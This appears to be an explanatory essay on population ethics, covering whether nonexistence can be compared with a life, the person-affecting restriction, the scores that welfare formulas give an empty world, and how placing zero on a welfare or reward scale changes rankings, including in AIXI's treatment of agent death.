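One can reject comparativism and still say that creating someone benefits her. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, argues that existence is good for a person if the good in her life outweighs the bad. He denies that it is better for her than never existing, because that would make nonexistence worse for someone who never exists. He calls the benefit noncomparative. Suppose we can create a person who will live happily to 80, create her with a happy life that ends at 60, or create nobody. On McMahan's view, either life would be good for her, and the longer one would be better for her than the shorter one, but neither would be better for her than never existing. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, takes a similar view and adds that nothing has even neutral value for someone who does not exist.

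Noncomparative harm gives us a reason not to create Tommy, since his life would be bad for him. Persson objects that we cannot tell whether we have reason to give someone a benefit without comparing it with the alternative, because giving it might deprive him of a greater benefit. Bykvist and Campbell agree that we have no reason to give someone a lesser benefit in place of a greater one. But they think we can still have a reason to give him a benefit when he would otherwise get none, including when he would otherwise not exist.

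McMahan's view treats happiness and misery alike. Many people do not, and think that a child's future misery is a reason not to have her while her future happiness is no reason to have her. Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores a form of comparativism that fits this reaction. On this view never existing is better for a person than a bad life but incomparable with a good one. He explains this through goods that matter only on some condition. I may want to scratch my nose if it itches. There are then three possibilities:

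- My nose itches and I scratch it, so the desire is satisfied.
- It itches and I can't scratch it, so the desire is frustrated.
- It doesn't itch, so the desire is cancelled.

Nebel suggests that everything good for a person may be good only on some condition that requires her to exist. Never existing would cancel all these goods. A miserable life would frustrate them, which is worse than cancelling them. A happy life would satisfy them, which is not better than cancelling them, just as I need not prefer an itch that I can scratch to having no itch.

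Even happy lives contain some frustration, so on this view they would be worse than nonexistence in some respects and better in none. This seems to imply that we should never create anyone. Nebel replies that an option can be worse in some respects and better in none without being worse overall, when some of the values involved are incomparable. He constructs three options in which the first is worse than the second in some respects and better in none, and the same is true of the second compared with the third and the third compared with the first. If this were enough to make an option worse overall, each option would be worse than one of the others, in a circle. This blocks the objection, but Nebel does not offer a complete theory of when a mixed life is worse than no life. He also accepts that his account does not suit a simple hedonist, who thinks pleasure is good unconditionally.

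Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, defends comparativism with a pair of cases. Suppose being a person requires enough of some property, such as a mental capacity. In the first case, Lucy has just enough of it, exists for one second and is destroyed, losing 80 years of good life. In the second, the thing destroyed has slightly too little of the property, so Lucy never exists. The cases are almost identical. But if comparativism is false, Lucy suffers a great loss in the first case and no one loses anything in the second, and we could make this difference as large as we liked by lengthening the life she would have had. Pummer finds this implausible and concludes that never existing must also be worse for Lucy, though he accepts that some people do not share his intuition.

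One could also deny that Lucy loses much by dying after a second. Nebel imagines an asteroid that kills both a human zygote and a twenty-year-old, each of whom would otherwise have lived happily to 80. Many people think the death is worse for the twenty-year-old, although the zygote loses twenty more years. On Nebel's account, very early death cancels most of the goods that an adult's death would frustrate. If so, Lucy's one-second life gives us little reason to say that never existing would be bad for her.

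### The person-affecting restriction

These disagreements matter for ranking outcomes if one accepts the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The restriction is plausible when the same people exist in both outcomes. If we made the happiest people less happy and improved no one else's life, welfare would be more equal, but few people would call this an improvement overall. The restriction explains why, since the change is better for no one.

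When the outcomes contain different people, we have to decide whose good counts. There are three common answers:

- Only people who are alive when we choose count.
- Only actual people count, meaning everyone who ever lives in the history that comes about, including people born later.
- Only people who exist in every available option count.

The first and third can leave out nearly everyone in the far future, and the consequences for policy depend on how a choice affects people already alive.

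All three face the non-identity problem, which arises because many choices that affect how well future people live also affect who they are. In McMahan's example, we can cause one person to exist and live to 80 or cause a different person to exist and live to 60, with the two equally happy while they live. The first outcome seems better. But if we choose the second, the person who lives to 60 has no complaint, since he has a good life and would not otherwise have existed, and no one who could have lived to 80 was deprived of the last twenty years.

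Parfit sharpened the problem with two medical programmes, one of which must be cancelled. Pregnancy Testing would prevent disability in 1,000 future children who will exist either way. Preconception Testing would cause 1,000 children without a disability to exist instead of 1,000 different children with one. Many people share Parfit's view that it does not matter which programme we cancel. If we count only people who are alive now, neither programme's effect on the children matters. If we count only people who exist in every option, we must keep Pregnancy Testing even if it would help only a single child, because each child affected by Preconception Testing would exist in only one of the two options.

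Counting actual people seems more generous but has its own defect. Persson describes a choice between creating a person with a good life and helping someone who will exist anyway. Suppose we add up the welfare of actual people in this case.

| Option | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Create Ana | 5 | 3 |
| Help Ben | Ω | 5 |

If we create Ana, she is actual and her welfare counts. The total is 8, compared with 5 if we had helped Ben, so creating her was better. If we help Ben instead, Ana never exists, so only Ben's welfare counts. He has 5 instead of 3, so helping him was better. Whichever option we choose turns out to be the better one.

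With a miserable life, the reverse happens. Suppose Ana would live at −5 and creating her would raise Ben from 3 to 5. If we create her, both lives count and the total is 0 instead of 3, so we should have refrained. If we refrain, only Ben counts, so we should have created her to help him. This ranking could not guide a choice, because the person choosing would have to know what she was going to do before she could learn which option was better.

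Persson uses his example to argue that noncomparative benefits cannot give us a reason to create people. Bykvist and Campbell reply that his argument succeeds only if the reason depends on who actually exists. We can say instead that we have a reason to create Ana because she would have a good life if we created her, which is true whether or not we do.

### The torment-world test

Suppose an AI can leave a planet lifeless or fill it with new people who will live in unrelieved torment. Everyone else, past and present, fares equally well either way. The lifeless planet is surely better, but two principles together rule this out:

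1. An outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. Existing is never better or worse for a person than never existing.

The tormented people exist in only one of the outcomes, so by the second principle the lifeless planet is not better for them. It is not better for anyone else, so by the first principle it is not the better outcome. The planet of torment is not better for anyone either, so neither outcome is better than the other.

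Rabinowicz and Arrhenius reach a similar result without an empty world. They compare a future of excellent lives with a future of hellish lives for entirely different people, and the two principles do not allow us to prefer the excellent one. They find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously accept both principles.

The lifeless planet cannot be exactly as good as each of the other two futures described at the outset. The good future is better than the miserable one because the same people exist in both and are better off in the good one. If the lifeless planet were exactly as good as each of them, transitivity would make the miserable future at least as good as the good one. The lifeless planet must therefore be incomparable with at least one of them. An AI could hold such a ranking without contradicting itself, but it still could not prefer a lifeless planet to one full of torment.

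Comparativists avoid the result by giving up the second principle. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius need a further change, because the tormented people never exist if the planet stays lifeless, and on their account nothing is better for people who never exist. They recognise this problem and point to a wider restriction proposed by the philosopher Nils Holtug, which requires only that the better outcome would be better for someone if at least one of the two outcomes came about. If the torment came about, the lifeless planet would be better for the victims. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can avoid this complication by counting possible people, since they think the lifeless planet is better for the victims whether or not the victims exist.

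If an outcome that is better for some people and worse for none is better overall, comparativism also implies that a planet of good lives is better than a lifeless one, and that each further good life improves it if no one else loses. Roberts accepts that never existing can be a loss for a person but denies that this loss matters morally. Nebel's asymmetric view avoids the implication by making only bad lives comparable with nonexistence. It is a further question whether adding good lives is neutral, and whether coming into existence is always a harm, as David Benatar claims.

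Parfit and Broome keep the second principle and give up the first. They can call the planet of torment worse without saying that it is worse for anyone than never existing. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Note on Pummer's "Worseness of nonexistence"* leaves out this option when it argues that non-comparativists cannot call a world with one lifelong torture victim worse than a world with no one. Bykvist and Campbell stay closer to the spirit of the restriction by appealing to what is good or bad for people. The torment is bad for its victims, and this can explain why we should prevent it even if nonexistence would not be better for them.

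The philosopher David Heyd appears to keep both principles. Rabinowicz and Arrhenius report that he denies existence can be worse for a person than nonexistence, and that he thinks a coherent person-regarding theory of value must leave out the welfare of merely possible people. He could still hold that creating people to suffer is wrong, since an act can be wrong without making the outcome worse. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) proposes a person-affecting view about reasons for action rather than the value of outcomes. On this view, reasons depend wholly on what could be said for or against an act from particular individuals' points of view. But an AI that chose only by ranking outcomes could not use a separate rule against creating torment, and the two principles would leave it without a preference.

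Giving up the strict restriction seems the safer option. The judgement that torment is worse than lifelessness is more secure than either principle, and we can keep it without settling whether a null life can be compared with a real one. We may still want to say that outcomes matter only because of how lives go for the people who live them, a weaker claim that leaves open how much a good life adds.

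## The score a formula gives to an outcome with nobody in it

Axiologies differ on how much a good life adds to an outcome. Many are formulas that turn the welfare levels of everyone who ever lives into a single score, and an AI could try to apply such a formula to any future, including the lifeless planet. But some formulas give no score when there is nobody to count. Others give one, but how it compares with the scores of inhabited outcomes depends on where we put zero on the welfare scale. The choice of zero does not affect how totals rank outcomes that all contain the same number of people.

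### Four formulas applied to nobody

The literature on population ethics mostly discusses four formulas. In each, X is an outcome, n is the number of people who ever live in it, and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are their welfare levels.

- Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare: V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
- Average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people: V(X) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n.
- Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed critical level α from each person's welfare before adding: V(X) = (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + … + (wₙ − α). A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above α. (Some versions replace the single level with a range.)
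- Variable-value utilitarianism multiplies average welfare by a function of population size: V(X) = average × g(n). The function g rises with the number of people but levels off towards a ceiling, so, as Greaves explains, the view resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

Suppose nobody ever lives in outcome E, ten people live at welfare 3 in P, and two people live at welfare 9 in Q. The critical level is 4. For the variable-value formula, we use a simple g from *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001), where g is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three and 3 for four or more.

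| Formula | E: nobody | P: ten people at 3 | Q: two people at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 30 | 18 |
| Average | undefined | 3 | 9 |
| Critical level of 4 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Variable value | undefined | 9 | 18 |

The total and critical-level formulas give E a score of 0 because the sum of an empty list is 0. With any other value, splitting a list into two parts and adding their sums would give the wrong total when one part is empty. The average formula gives E no score because it would divide 0 by 0, which is undefined.

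A score of 0 gives E a definite position in the ranking. On the total view, E is worse than P and Q and exactly as good as an outcome with two people in a lifelong coma. If the critical level is 4, the comatose pair scores −8, so E is better than that outcome. At that level E is also better than P, although everyone in P has a life worth living.

The total view has a second formula. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, writes it as the number of people times their average welfare. For P this gives 10 × 3 = 30, the same as the sum, and the two formulas agree about every inhabited outcome. For E, however, the second formula multiplies 0 by an average that does not exist. The result is undefined, because the rule that zero times anything is zero applies only to numbers.

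The variable-value formula has this problem too, even if we set g(0) to 0. The problem comes from the average in the formula, not from the idea that extra people matter less as the population grows. Greaves describes another view that includes this idea, which the philosopher Theodore Sider constructed as a counterexample and did not endorse. It lists people with good lives from best off to worst off, gives each successive life a smaller weight, and adds up the results, with a similar sum for bad lives. Because it uses sums instead of an average, it gives E a score of 0. However, it also implies that taking 40 units of welfare from someone at 100 and giving them to someone at 20 would make the outcome worse, which is a different defect.

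### Filling the gap

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) excludes worlds without welfare subjects because average utilitarianism does not evaluate them. Blackorby and colleagues point out that any theory based only on welfare can cover the outcome in which no one ever lives, which they call the null alternative, if we stipulate a critical level for it. This is the level of welfare at which an outcome with one person is exactly as good as an outcome with nobody.

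Call this level c₀. A world with one person at c₀ has an average of c₀, so on the average view E must also score c₀. If c₀ is 0, the order from best to worst is Q, P, E. If it is 5, the order is Q, E, P, and if it is 10, the order is E, Q, P. The average view ranks inhabited outcomes the same way in all three cases, so those rankings give us no reason to prefer one value of c₀. A programmer who sets the average of an empty list to 0, perhaps only to prevent a crash, has chosen the first order.

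The total view's rankings of inhabited outcomes do not determine where E ranks either. We could keep all of those rankings and set c₀ at 20, which would make E worse than P, whose total is 30, and better than Q, whose total is 18. But this would conflict with a principle that makes the total view attractive, which Blackorby and colleagues call existence independence. Under this principle, the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on how well off people are, or whether they exist at all, if the two outcomes are the same for them. Blackorby and colleagues imagine a parent deciding between spending more on a disabled child and having a second child. The ancient mathematician Euclid is equally well off either way, and it seems that the parent should not have to know how good his life was, or whether he lived at all.

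If the principle covers the null alternative, it fixes c₀, the critical level for a population of nobody. Suppose adding Ana at welfare 9 would improve a history in which only Euclid lives. If Euclid's existence makes no difference, adding Ana to a history with nobody in it must also be an improvement. So c₀ is the same as the critical level for any other population, which is 0 on the total view and α on the critical-level view, and E's score is 0 on both. This argument does not help defenders of the average view, who reject existence independence. On their view, whether the parent should have the second child can depend on how well Euclid lived.

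The average view does rank the futures that an AI could bring about, since people have already lived. Suppose that 100 people have lived at an average of 5. The all-time average stays at 5 if nobody follows (E), falls to about 4.8 if the ten people follow (P), and rises to about 5.1 if the two people follow (Q). The order from best to worst is Q, E, P, the same as with a critical level of 5. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the unaffected population is large enough, the average view converges with a critical-level view whose level is that population's average. An AI that followed the average view would therefore need to know how well past people lived, including those in the Bronze Age, to judge whether an empty future was better than ten more lives at 3.

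### Moving the zero

Suppose we now lower every welfare number by 5. This changes the numbers we use to describe people's lives but not the lives themselves, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't make a cold day warmer. The ten people in P are now at −2, for a total of −20, and the two people in Q are at 4, for a total of 8. E's total is still 0. On the total view, E is now better than P, and Q is better than both.

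Subtracting k from every level lowers an outcome's total by k for each person in it. P loses 10k, Q loses 2k, and E loses nothing.

| Amount subtracted (k) | E | P | Q | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 18 | P, Q, E |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 14 | Q, P, E |
| 5 | 0 | −20 | 8 | Q, E, P |
| 10 | 0 | −70 | −2 | E, Q, P |

If two outcomes contain the same number of people, their totals fall by the same amount, so the shift cannot change their ranking. An economist comparing two tax policies for a fixed population can therefore put zero wherever is convenient. If the numbers of people differ, the larger population's total falls by more, and a large enough shift can reverse the ranking. E is an extreme case because it contains no one, so its total does not fall at all. Changing the unit preserves the ranking even when the numbers of people differ. If we double every welfare level,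 P and Q get 60 and 36 and E stays at 0, so the order is the same.

Temperature shows why the choice of zero matters. Two rooms at −5°C have a total temperature of −10, which is less than the total of 0 for no rooms. In Fahrenheit, the same rooms are at 23° each and total 46, which is more than 0. We can't conclude anything about the rooms from this, because the zero on each scale is arbitrary. Brown points out that welfare totals for populations of different sizes are likewise ill-defined unless the welfare scale has a non-arbitrary zero, as scales of length and weight do. In *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) show more generally that avoiding impossibility results requires stronger assumptions about how we can measure and compare welfare when populations vary than when they are fixed.

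An AI that put the zero of its welfare scale in the wrong place would in effect follow a different axiology. If its zero were 5 points too high, it would subtract 5 from everyone's welfare before adding up the results, as critical-level utilitarianism does with a critical level of 5. A designer who meant to build a total utilitarian could therefore misread a scale and build a critical-level utilitarian, which would sometimes rank an empty planet above one full of people whose lives are worth living.

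The opposite mistake makes adding bad lives count as an improvement. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, consider a rule in which each person's welfare is proportional to their income. They assume that a life is worth living only above some positive income. Adding up welfare on this scale favours creating anyone who would have any income, including people too poor for their lives to be worth living. They point out that the rule is not total utilitarianism, despite the resemblance, because zero on its scale does not mark a neutral life.

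On the average view, subtracting 5 from everyone leaves the order of P and Q unchanged, because every average also falls by 5. But the order of P and E can change once we have stipulated a score for E. If that score is fixed at 0, P is better than E before the shift, when its average is 3, and worse afterward, when its average is −2. To prevent this, E's score has to move with the scale, and it will do so only if we specified it as a kind of life instead of a bare number.

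### Where to put zero

Blackorby and colleagues, like Broome, set zero at a life without experiences. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga add that a life should be compared with this zero from the viewpoint of the person living it, though their results do not depend on this choice. Blackorby and colleagues' 1997 paper describes a life below neutrality as one whose experiences a rational, fully informed and self-interested person would prefer not to have.

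These definitions agree only if being alive has no value apart from what a life contains. If it were good in itself, even a life in a coma would be somewhat good, and a neutral life would have to contain something bad to balance it. *The Neutrality of Life* argues that, however the value of being alive depends on the length of a life, either very long lives with no pleasure, knowledge or other goods would be better than good human lives, or very short lives containing only suffering would be worth living. The paper finds both results unacceptable and concludes that being alive is neutral in itself, which supports putting zero at the empty life.

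Brown examines another approach, which judges a life by how its value changes as it gets longer. We imagine the life ending earlier, with everything up to that point unchanged. A life is good if every extension makes it better, bad if every extension makes it worse, and neutral if extensions make no difference. For a life with ups and downs, we can compare its full value with the value it approaches as we cut it shorter and shorter.

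The method fails for some theories of wellbeing. Suppose a life's value is the average value of its moments. A life that stays at 2 has a value of 2 however long it lasts, so it counts as neutral. Another life starts at 0 and improves steadily, ending with an average of 1. Each extension raises its average, so it counts as good, even though it is worse than the neutral life. No scale can give the good life a positive number and the neutral life zero while still ranking the neutral life higher. Brown shows that no definition of this kind works for every theory of wellbeing, so anyone using one has to rule some theories out first.

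Survey estimates of the neutral point can differ widely even within a single study. In a British pilot survey reported by Dupret and Plant, which used a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction, respondents gave an average of 1.26 when asked when life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when asked where the balance lies between being satisfied and dissatisfied. If the ten people in P had reported 3 out of 10, their total would be 17.4 using the first answer and −23 using the second, so their lives would count as better than an outcome with nobody in it under the first wording and worse under the second.

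Dupret and Plant report that, in a survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain, the neutral point was similar whether the questions were about saving people from dying (2.39) or from nonexistence (2.54). Philosophers who deny that existence can be better than nonexistence would expect the questions about nonexistence to be much harder to answer.

Dupret and Plant think the right number may depend on what wellbeing is. A hedonist could put the neutral point at the middle of a happiness scale, where people are neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who thinks wellbeing is life satisfaction might let each person decide where the neutral point lies. Putting it at 5 on a satisfaction scale would imply that extending the lives of many people around the world is bad for them, while putting it at 0 would imply that no life could be bad, since the scale has nothing lower.

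They recommend that researchers show how their results change with the neutral point. An AI could do the same when it compares futures. In the example above, Q is the best outcome whenever the amount subtracted is between 1.5 and 9, so someone who knows only that the zero is in that range could still choose Q. The ranking of E and P reverses at 3, so it would be unwise to choose irreversibly between them without knowing more about where zero lies.

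### When the agent drops out of the sum

In reinforcement learning, a formula can also give a score of 0 to a future in which the agent no longer exists. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept from its environment, made up of an observation and a number called the reward. It chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

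In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such an agent. Roughly, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler programs. It revises these weights as percepts arrive and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to reason about what very capable agents might do.

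The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next percept can add up to less than 1. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and a program that has stopped assigns no probability to any further percept. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. A probability assignment that may add up to less than 1 is called a semimeasure. If AIXI gives 0.5 to one percept, 0.3 to another and nothing to any others, 0.2 is missing.

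Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. By death they mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The chance of death after an action is 1 minus the combined probability of all possible percepts:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action)

Here ν is the semimeasure, e is a possible next percept, and Σ means that we add over all of them.

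They prove in Theorem 5 that this treatment of death is equivalent to an explicit one. They take any environment with missing probability and build a second environment that assigns this probability to a death percept, which always has a reward of 0 and repeats forever once it arrives. Every policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the same value in both environments because the second only adds terms that contain a reward of 0. If both percepts in the example above carry a reward of 1, the expected reward for that step is 0.8 whether we leave out the missing 0.2 or multiply it by 0. The agent therefore treats death as worth exactly 0, although no one specified that value.

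Whether the agent avoids or seeks death then depends on how the other rewards compare with 0. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that already knows its true environment and always has at least one action whose value is not 0. If no reward is below 0, the agent will never take an action that leads to certain immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available, because every alternative is worth less than 0 (Theorem 8). Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] would therefore make death the best possible result instead of the worst.

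In most reinforcement learning theory, adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The exception here works like the shifted welfare scale, with steps in place of people. Lowering each reward by k subtracts k from the agent's total for every step it survives, with later steps discounted, so a longer life loses more than a shorter one. Death keeps the same score because it has no rewards to lower, just as E keeps its score because it has no people.

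Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that received them would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, before it could become dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a risk, since it might not choose a safe way to end itself.

Experience cannot easily correct AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Each time it survives a dangerous step, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe, because it could never observe its own death, the only event that would show otherwise. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of death, on the path it actually follows, tends to zero even if the danger is real. It may still expect other actions to kill it. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, it gains no evidence that jumping is safe.

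### The perilous environment

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must weigh a higher reward against a chance of death. At each step, the agent can choose action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the first reward is multiplied by 1/2 and the second by 1/4.

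An agent that always chooses action 1 gets:

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

An agent that always chooses action 2 survives the first step with probability 1/2, the first two with probability 1/4, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities by the weights gives:

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

Action 1 is the better choice. If we subtract 3 from each reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always choosing action 1 is then worth −2, while always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3, so action 2, the riskier one, becomes the better choice. It loses less at each step and tends to end the losses sooner.

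The choice can reverse even when every reward stays positive. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward makes the two policies equally good, at 0.5 each, and subtracting slightly more makes action 2 better. Theorem 7 does not rule this out, because it covers only certain death. An agent with positive rewards may still accept a high risk of death for a better reward, and how much risk it accepts depends on where the designer set zero on the reward scale.

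One remedy is to include death as an explicit state with its own reward and to shift that reward along with the others. Wyeth and Hutter propose a more radical change, which is to treat missing probability as ignorance. They see no strong argument that it generally matches an agent's chance of dying. When a program stops producing output, the agent loses a prediction, but the world and the agent in it may continue.

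On this reading, a semimeasure represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability differently over possible continuations. The agent can then evaluate a policy by its worst case, the lowest expected reward it has under any of these distributions. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this value with a Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities do not add up to 1.

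If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The value is then the same as on the death reading, so Wyeth and Hutter recover the standard formula as a special case. In the perilous environment, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation after a missing prediction is a reward of 1 at every later step. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, which is higher than the value of action 1.

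| How the agent treats missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, after subtracting 3 | Always 2, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| As death, with a reward that shifts too | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| As ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |

Only the ranking in the first row reverses. In the other two, every possible history has a reward at every step, so subtracting 3 from each reward lowers both policies' scores by 3. The ignorance reading removes the dependence on zero by assuming that the agent will keep receiving rewards. If the interaction ends half the time, an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance chooses action 2 because of rewards it may never get. The second row keeps the possibility of death and is more suitable if the danger is real, but the designer has to decide what value to give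 death.

Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and that one might look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. But the worst-case rule has the technical advantage that, for suitable utility functions, a program can compute ever better estimates that approach its values from below. This is not generally possible on the death reading when some rewards are negative.

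### The end of the agent and the end of welfare

These theorems concern idealised agents. Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave the same way, since no one can build the agents they study and real systems may differ in ways their analysis leaves out. A language model trained partly by reinforcement learning does not calculate its chance of death from a semimeasure, and its behaviour may not depend on the sign of its rewards in this way.

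The death of an agent is also very different from an empty world. AIXI's rewards are not welfare, and AIXI might be an evaluator without being a welfare subject. If it shuts down on a planet with billions of people, its formula gives 0 to everything that follows, although those people may go on living well or badly. If the people die and AIXI keeps running, its rewards may continue as before. The 0 for the agent's death is an empty sum over rewards, while the 0 for E is an empty sum over lives.

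Replacing rewards with a more general goal does not fully solve this problem. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, including ones that assign a chosen value to a history that ends. But a history in their framework is a record of the agent's actions and percepts. Suppose two futures are identical until the agent's last percept, after which people flourish in one and the planet is lifeless in the other. Both contain the same history, so any such utility function must give them the same value. Elliot's attitudes were about the forest itself, so he could approve of a forest in a world where he never existed. A designer could reward the agent for evidence, gathered while it is still running, that people will flourish later. But the agent would then be pursuing the evidence, which it could obtain even if people did not flourish.

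## Whether adding good lives can count for nothing

On the total view, every life worth living makes an outcome better, so a planet full of good lives ranks above a lifeless one. Many people doubt the first claim. They want people's lives to go well but don't think the world needs more people. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If he was right, an AI that filled a lifeless planet with happy people would not have made anything better.

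In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) describes the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, apart from the effects on everyone else. The intuition covers many levels of welfare, which he calls the neutral range. Few people are neutral about adding a life full of suffering, and some think adding an extremely good life would make the world better.

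Broome concludes that we do not count the goodness of a new person's life as a reason for creating her. Concern about scarce resources does not seem to explain this intuition, because people who already exist use resources too, and we work hard to keep them alive. The intuition affects how we evaluate policies. Safer roads save people who go on to have children and grandchildren, and the welfare of all these descendants is usually much greater than that of the people saved. Economists who put a value on road safety routinely leave the descendants out, which makes sense only if adding them is neutral.

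### Neutral as equally good

In its simplest precise form, the intuition is that a world with a neutral addition is exactly as good as the world without it. Suppose Ana's welfare is 5, and Ben might never exist or might live with a welfare of 5 or 6.

| World | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben never exists | 5 | Ω |
| Ben lives at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben lives at 6 | 5 | 6 |

If adding Ben at either level is neutral, then (5, 5) and (5, 6) are each exactly as good as (5, Ω). Equal goodness is transitive, so (5, 5) must be exactly as good as (5, 6). But the same two people exist in both, and (5, 6) is better for Ben and no worse for Ana, so it is better by the principle of personal good. On this reading of neutrality, at most one level of welfare can be neutral, which contradicts the intuition that many are.

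One could reply that it doesn't matter whether Ben exists, but that if he does, his life should go as well as possible. In *The Value of a Person* (Broome and Morton, 1994), Broome grants that this is sensible advice for Ben's parents. They may have no child, or have Ben and give him a life at 6, but they should not give him 5 when they could give him 6. Broome denies that the reply can describe how good the three worlds are, and illustrates this with someone who wants a calm sea only if she is going to cross the Channel. She prefers a calm crossing to a rough one, so she cannot be exactly indifferent between staying at home and each of the two crossings. If staying at home is exactly as good as a rough crossing, a calm crossing must be better than staying at home.

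### Neutral as incomparable

Broome's co-author, Adam Morton, points out that neutrality has no formal problem if some outcomes are incomparable in value. Both (5, 5) and (5, 6) can be incomparable with (5, Ω) even though (5, 6) is better than (5, 5), just as both legal careers can be incomparable with the musical one.

A different problem arises when adding a person also makes someone else worse or better off. Mogensen gives an example of each. Each pair lists Ana's welfare first and Ben's second.

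| Case | Without Ben | With Ben, unequal | With Ben, equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana loses | (5, Ω) | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Ana gains | (5, Ω) | (6, 1) | (5, 5) |

Take the loss first. If we move from (5, Ω) to (4, 4), Ana loses 1 and Ben comes into existence with a life worth living. Someone who is neutral about Ben would expect the result to be worse, because of Ana's loss. The following argument shows that it is not:

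1. Adding Ben at 1 is neutral, so (5, Ω) is not better than (5, 1).
2. (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because the same people exist in both and (4, 4) has a higher total, shared equally. Philosophers call this principle non-anti-egalitarianism.
3. If (5, Ω) were better than (4, 4), it would also be better than (5, 1), because betterness is transitive. This contradicts the first step.
4. So (5, Ω) is not better than (4, 4).

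The argument conflicts with what the philosopher Johann Frick calls the decomposition principle, that a bad change and a neutral change must add up to a bad change. In Broome's example, the loss is a life cut short at sixty instead of eighty. Ben's existence was supposed to count for nothing, yet it prevents the loss of those twenty years from making the world worse. Broome calls this neutrality greedy because it stops other good and bad things from counting.

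The same principles imply that adding Ben can leave the world no better even when Ana gains. The world (5, 5) is better than (6, 1) because its total welfare is higher, at 10 instead of 7, and equally shared. If (6, 1) were better than (5, Ω), then by transitivity (5, 5) would also be better than (5, Ω). But (5, 5) differs from (5, Ω) only in that Ben exists at level 5, which is neutral. So (6, 1) is not better than (5, Ω), although Ana is better off in it and Ben has a life worth living.

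Greed therefore affects worlds that add some bad lives along with many good ones, and it can also cancel reasons to prevent human extinction that have nothing to do with creating more people.

### Broome's case against neutrality

In his paper with Morton, Broome considered a definition of neutrality on which it never cancels anything, and called it the constituency principle. Suppose two worlds contain the same people, except that one contains an extra person with a good life. On this principle, the better world is whichever is better for the people who exist in both. An example with three people shows that the principle contradicts itself.

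| World | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | Ω |
| Y | 2 | Ω | Ω |
| Z | 3 | Ω | 1 |

Only Ana exists in both X and Y, and she is better off in Y, so Y is better than X. She is also the only person in both Y and Z, and she is better off in Z, so Z is better than Y and therefore better than X. But X and Z each contain one life at 3 and one life at 1, and differ only in who lives which life, so they must be equally good. So neutrality about a range of levels cannot mean that we may always ignore the added people.

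Broome thinks this defeats the purpose of the intuition, which was to let us ignore population when we evaluate other things. His main example is global warming, which in 2005 he expected to cause hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year for as long as anyone could foresee, and tens of millions altogether. It will also change how many people ever live, because people who die young have fewer descendants and mass migration affects birth rates. These changes are probably large, since they continue through the generations. The more two populations differ in size, the more room there is for incomparability, and the more easily a neutral change can cancel the deaths. Someone who accepts a neutral range would therefore have to conclude that global warming is probably neither good nor bad. The same goes for a new tax, since taxes affect how many children people have. Broome finds this absurd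 and gives up the intuition.

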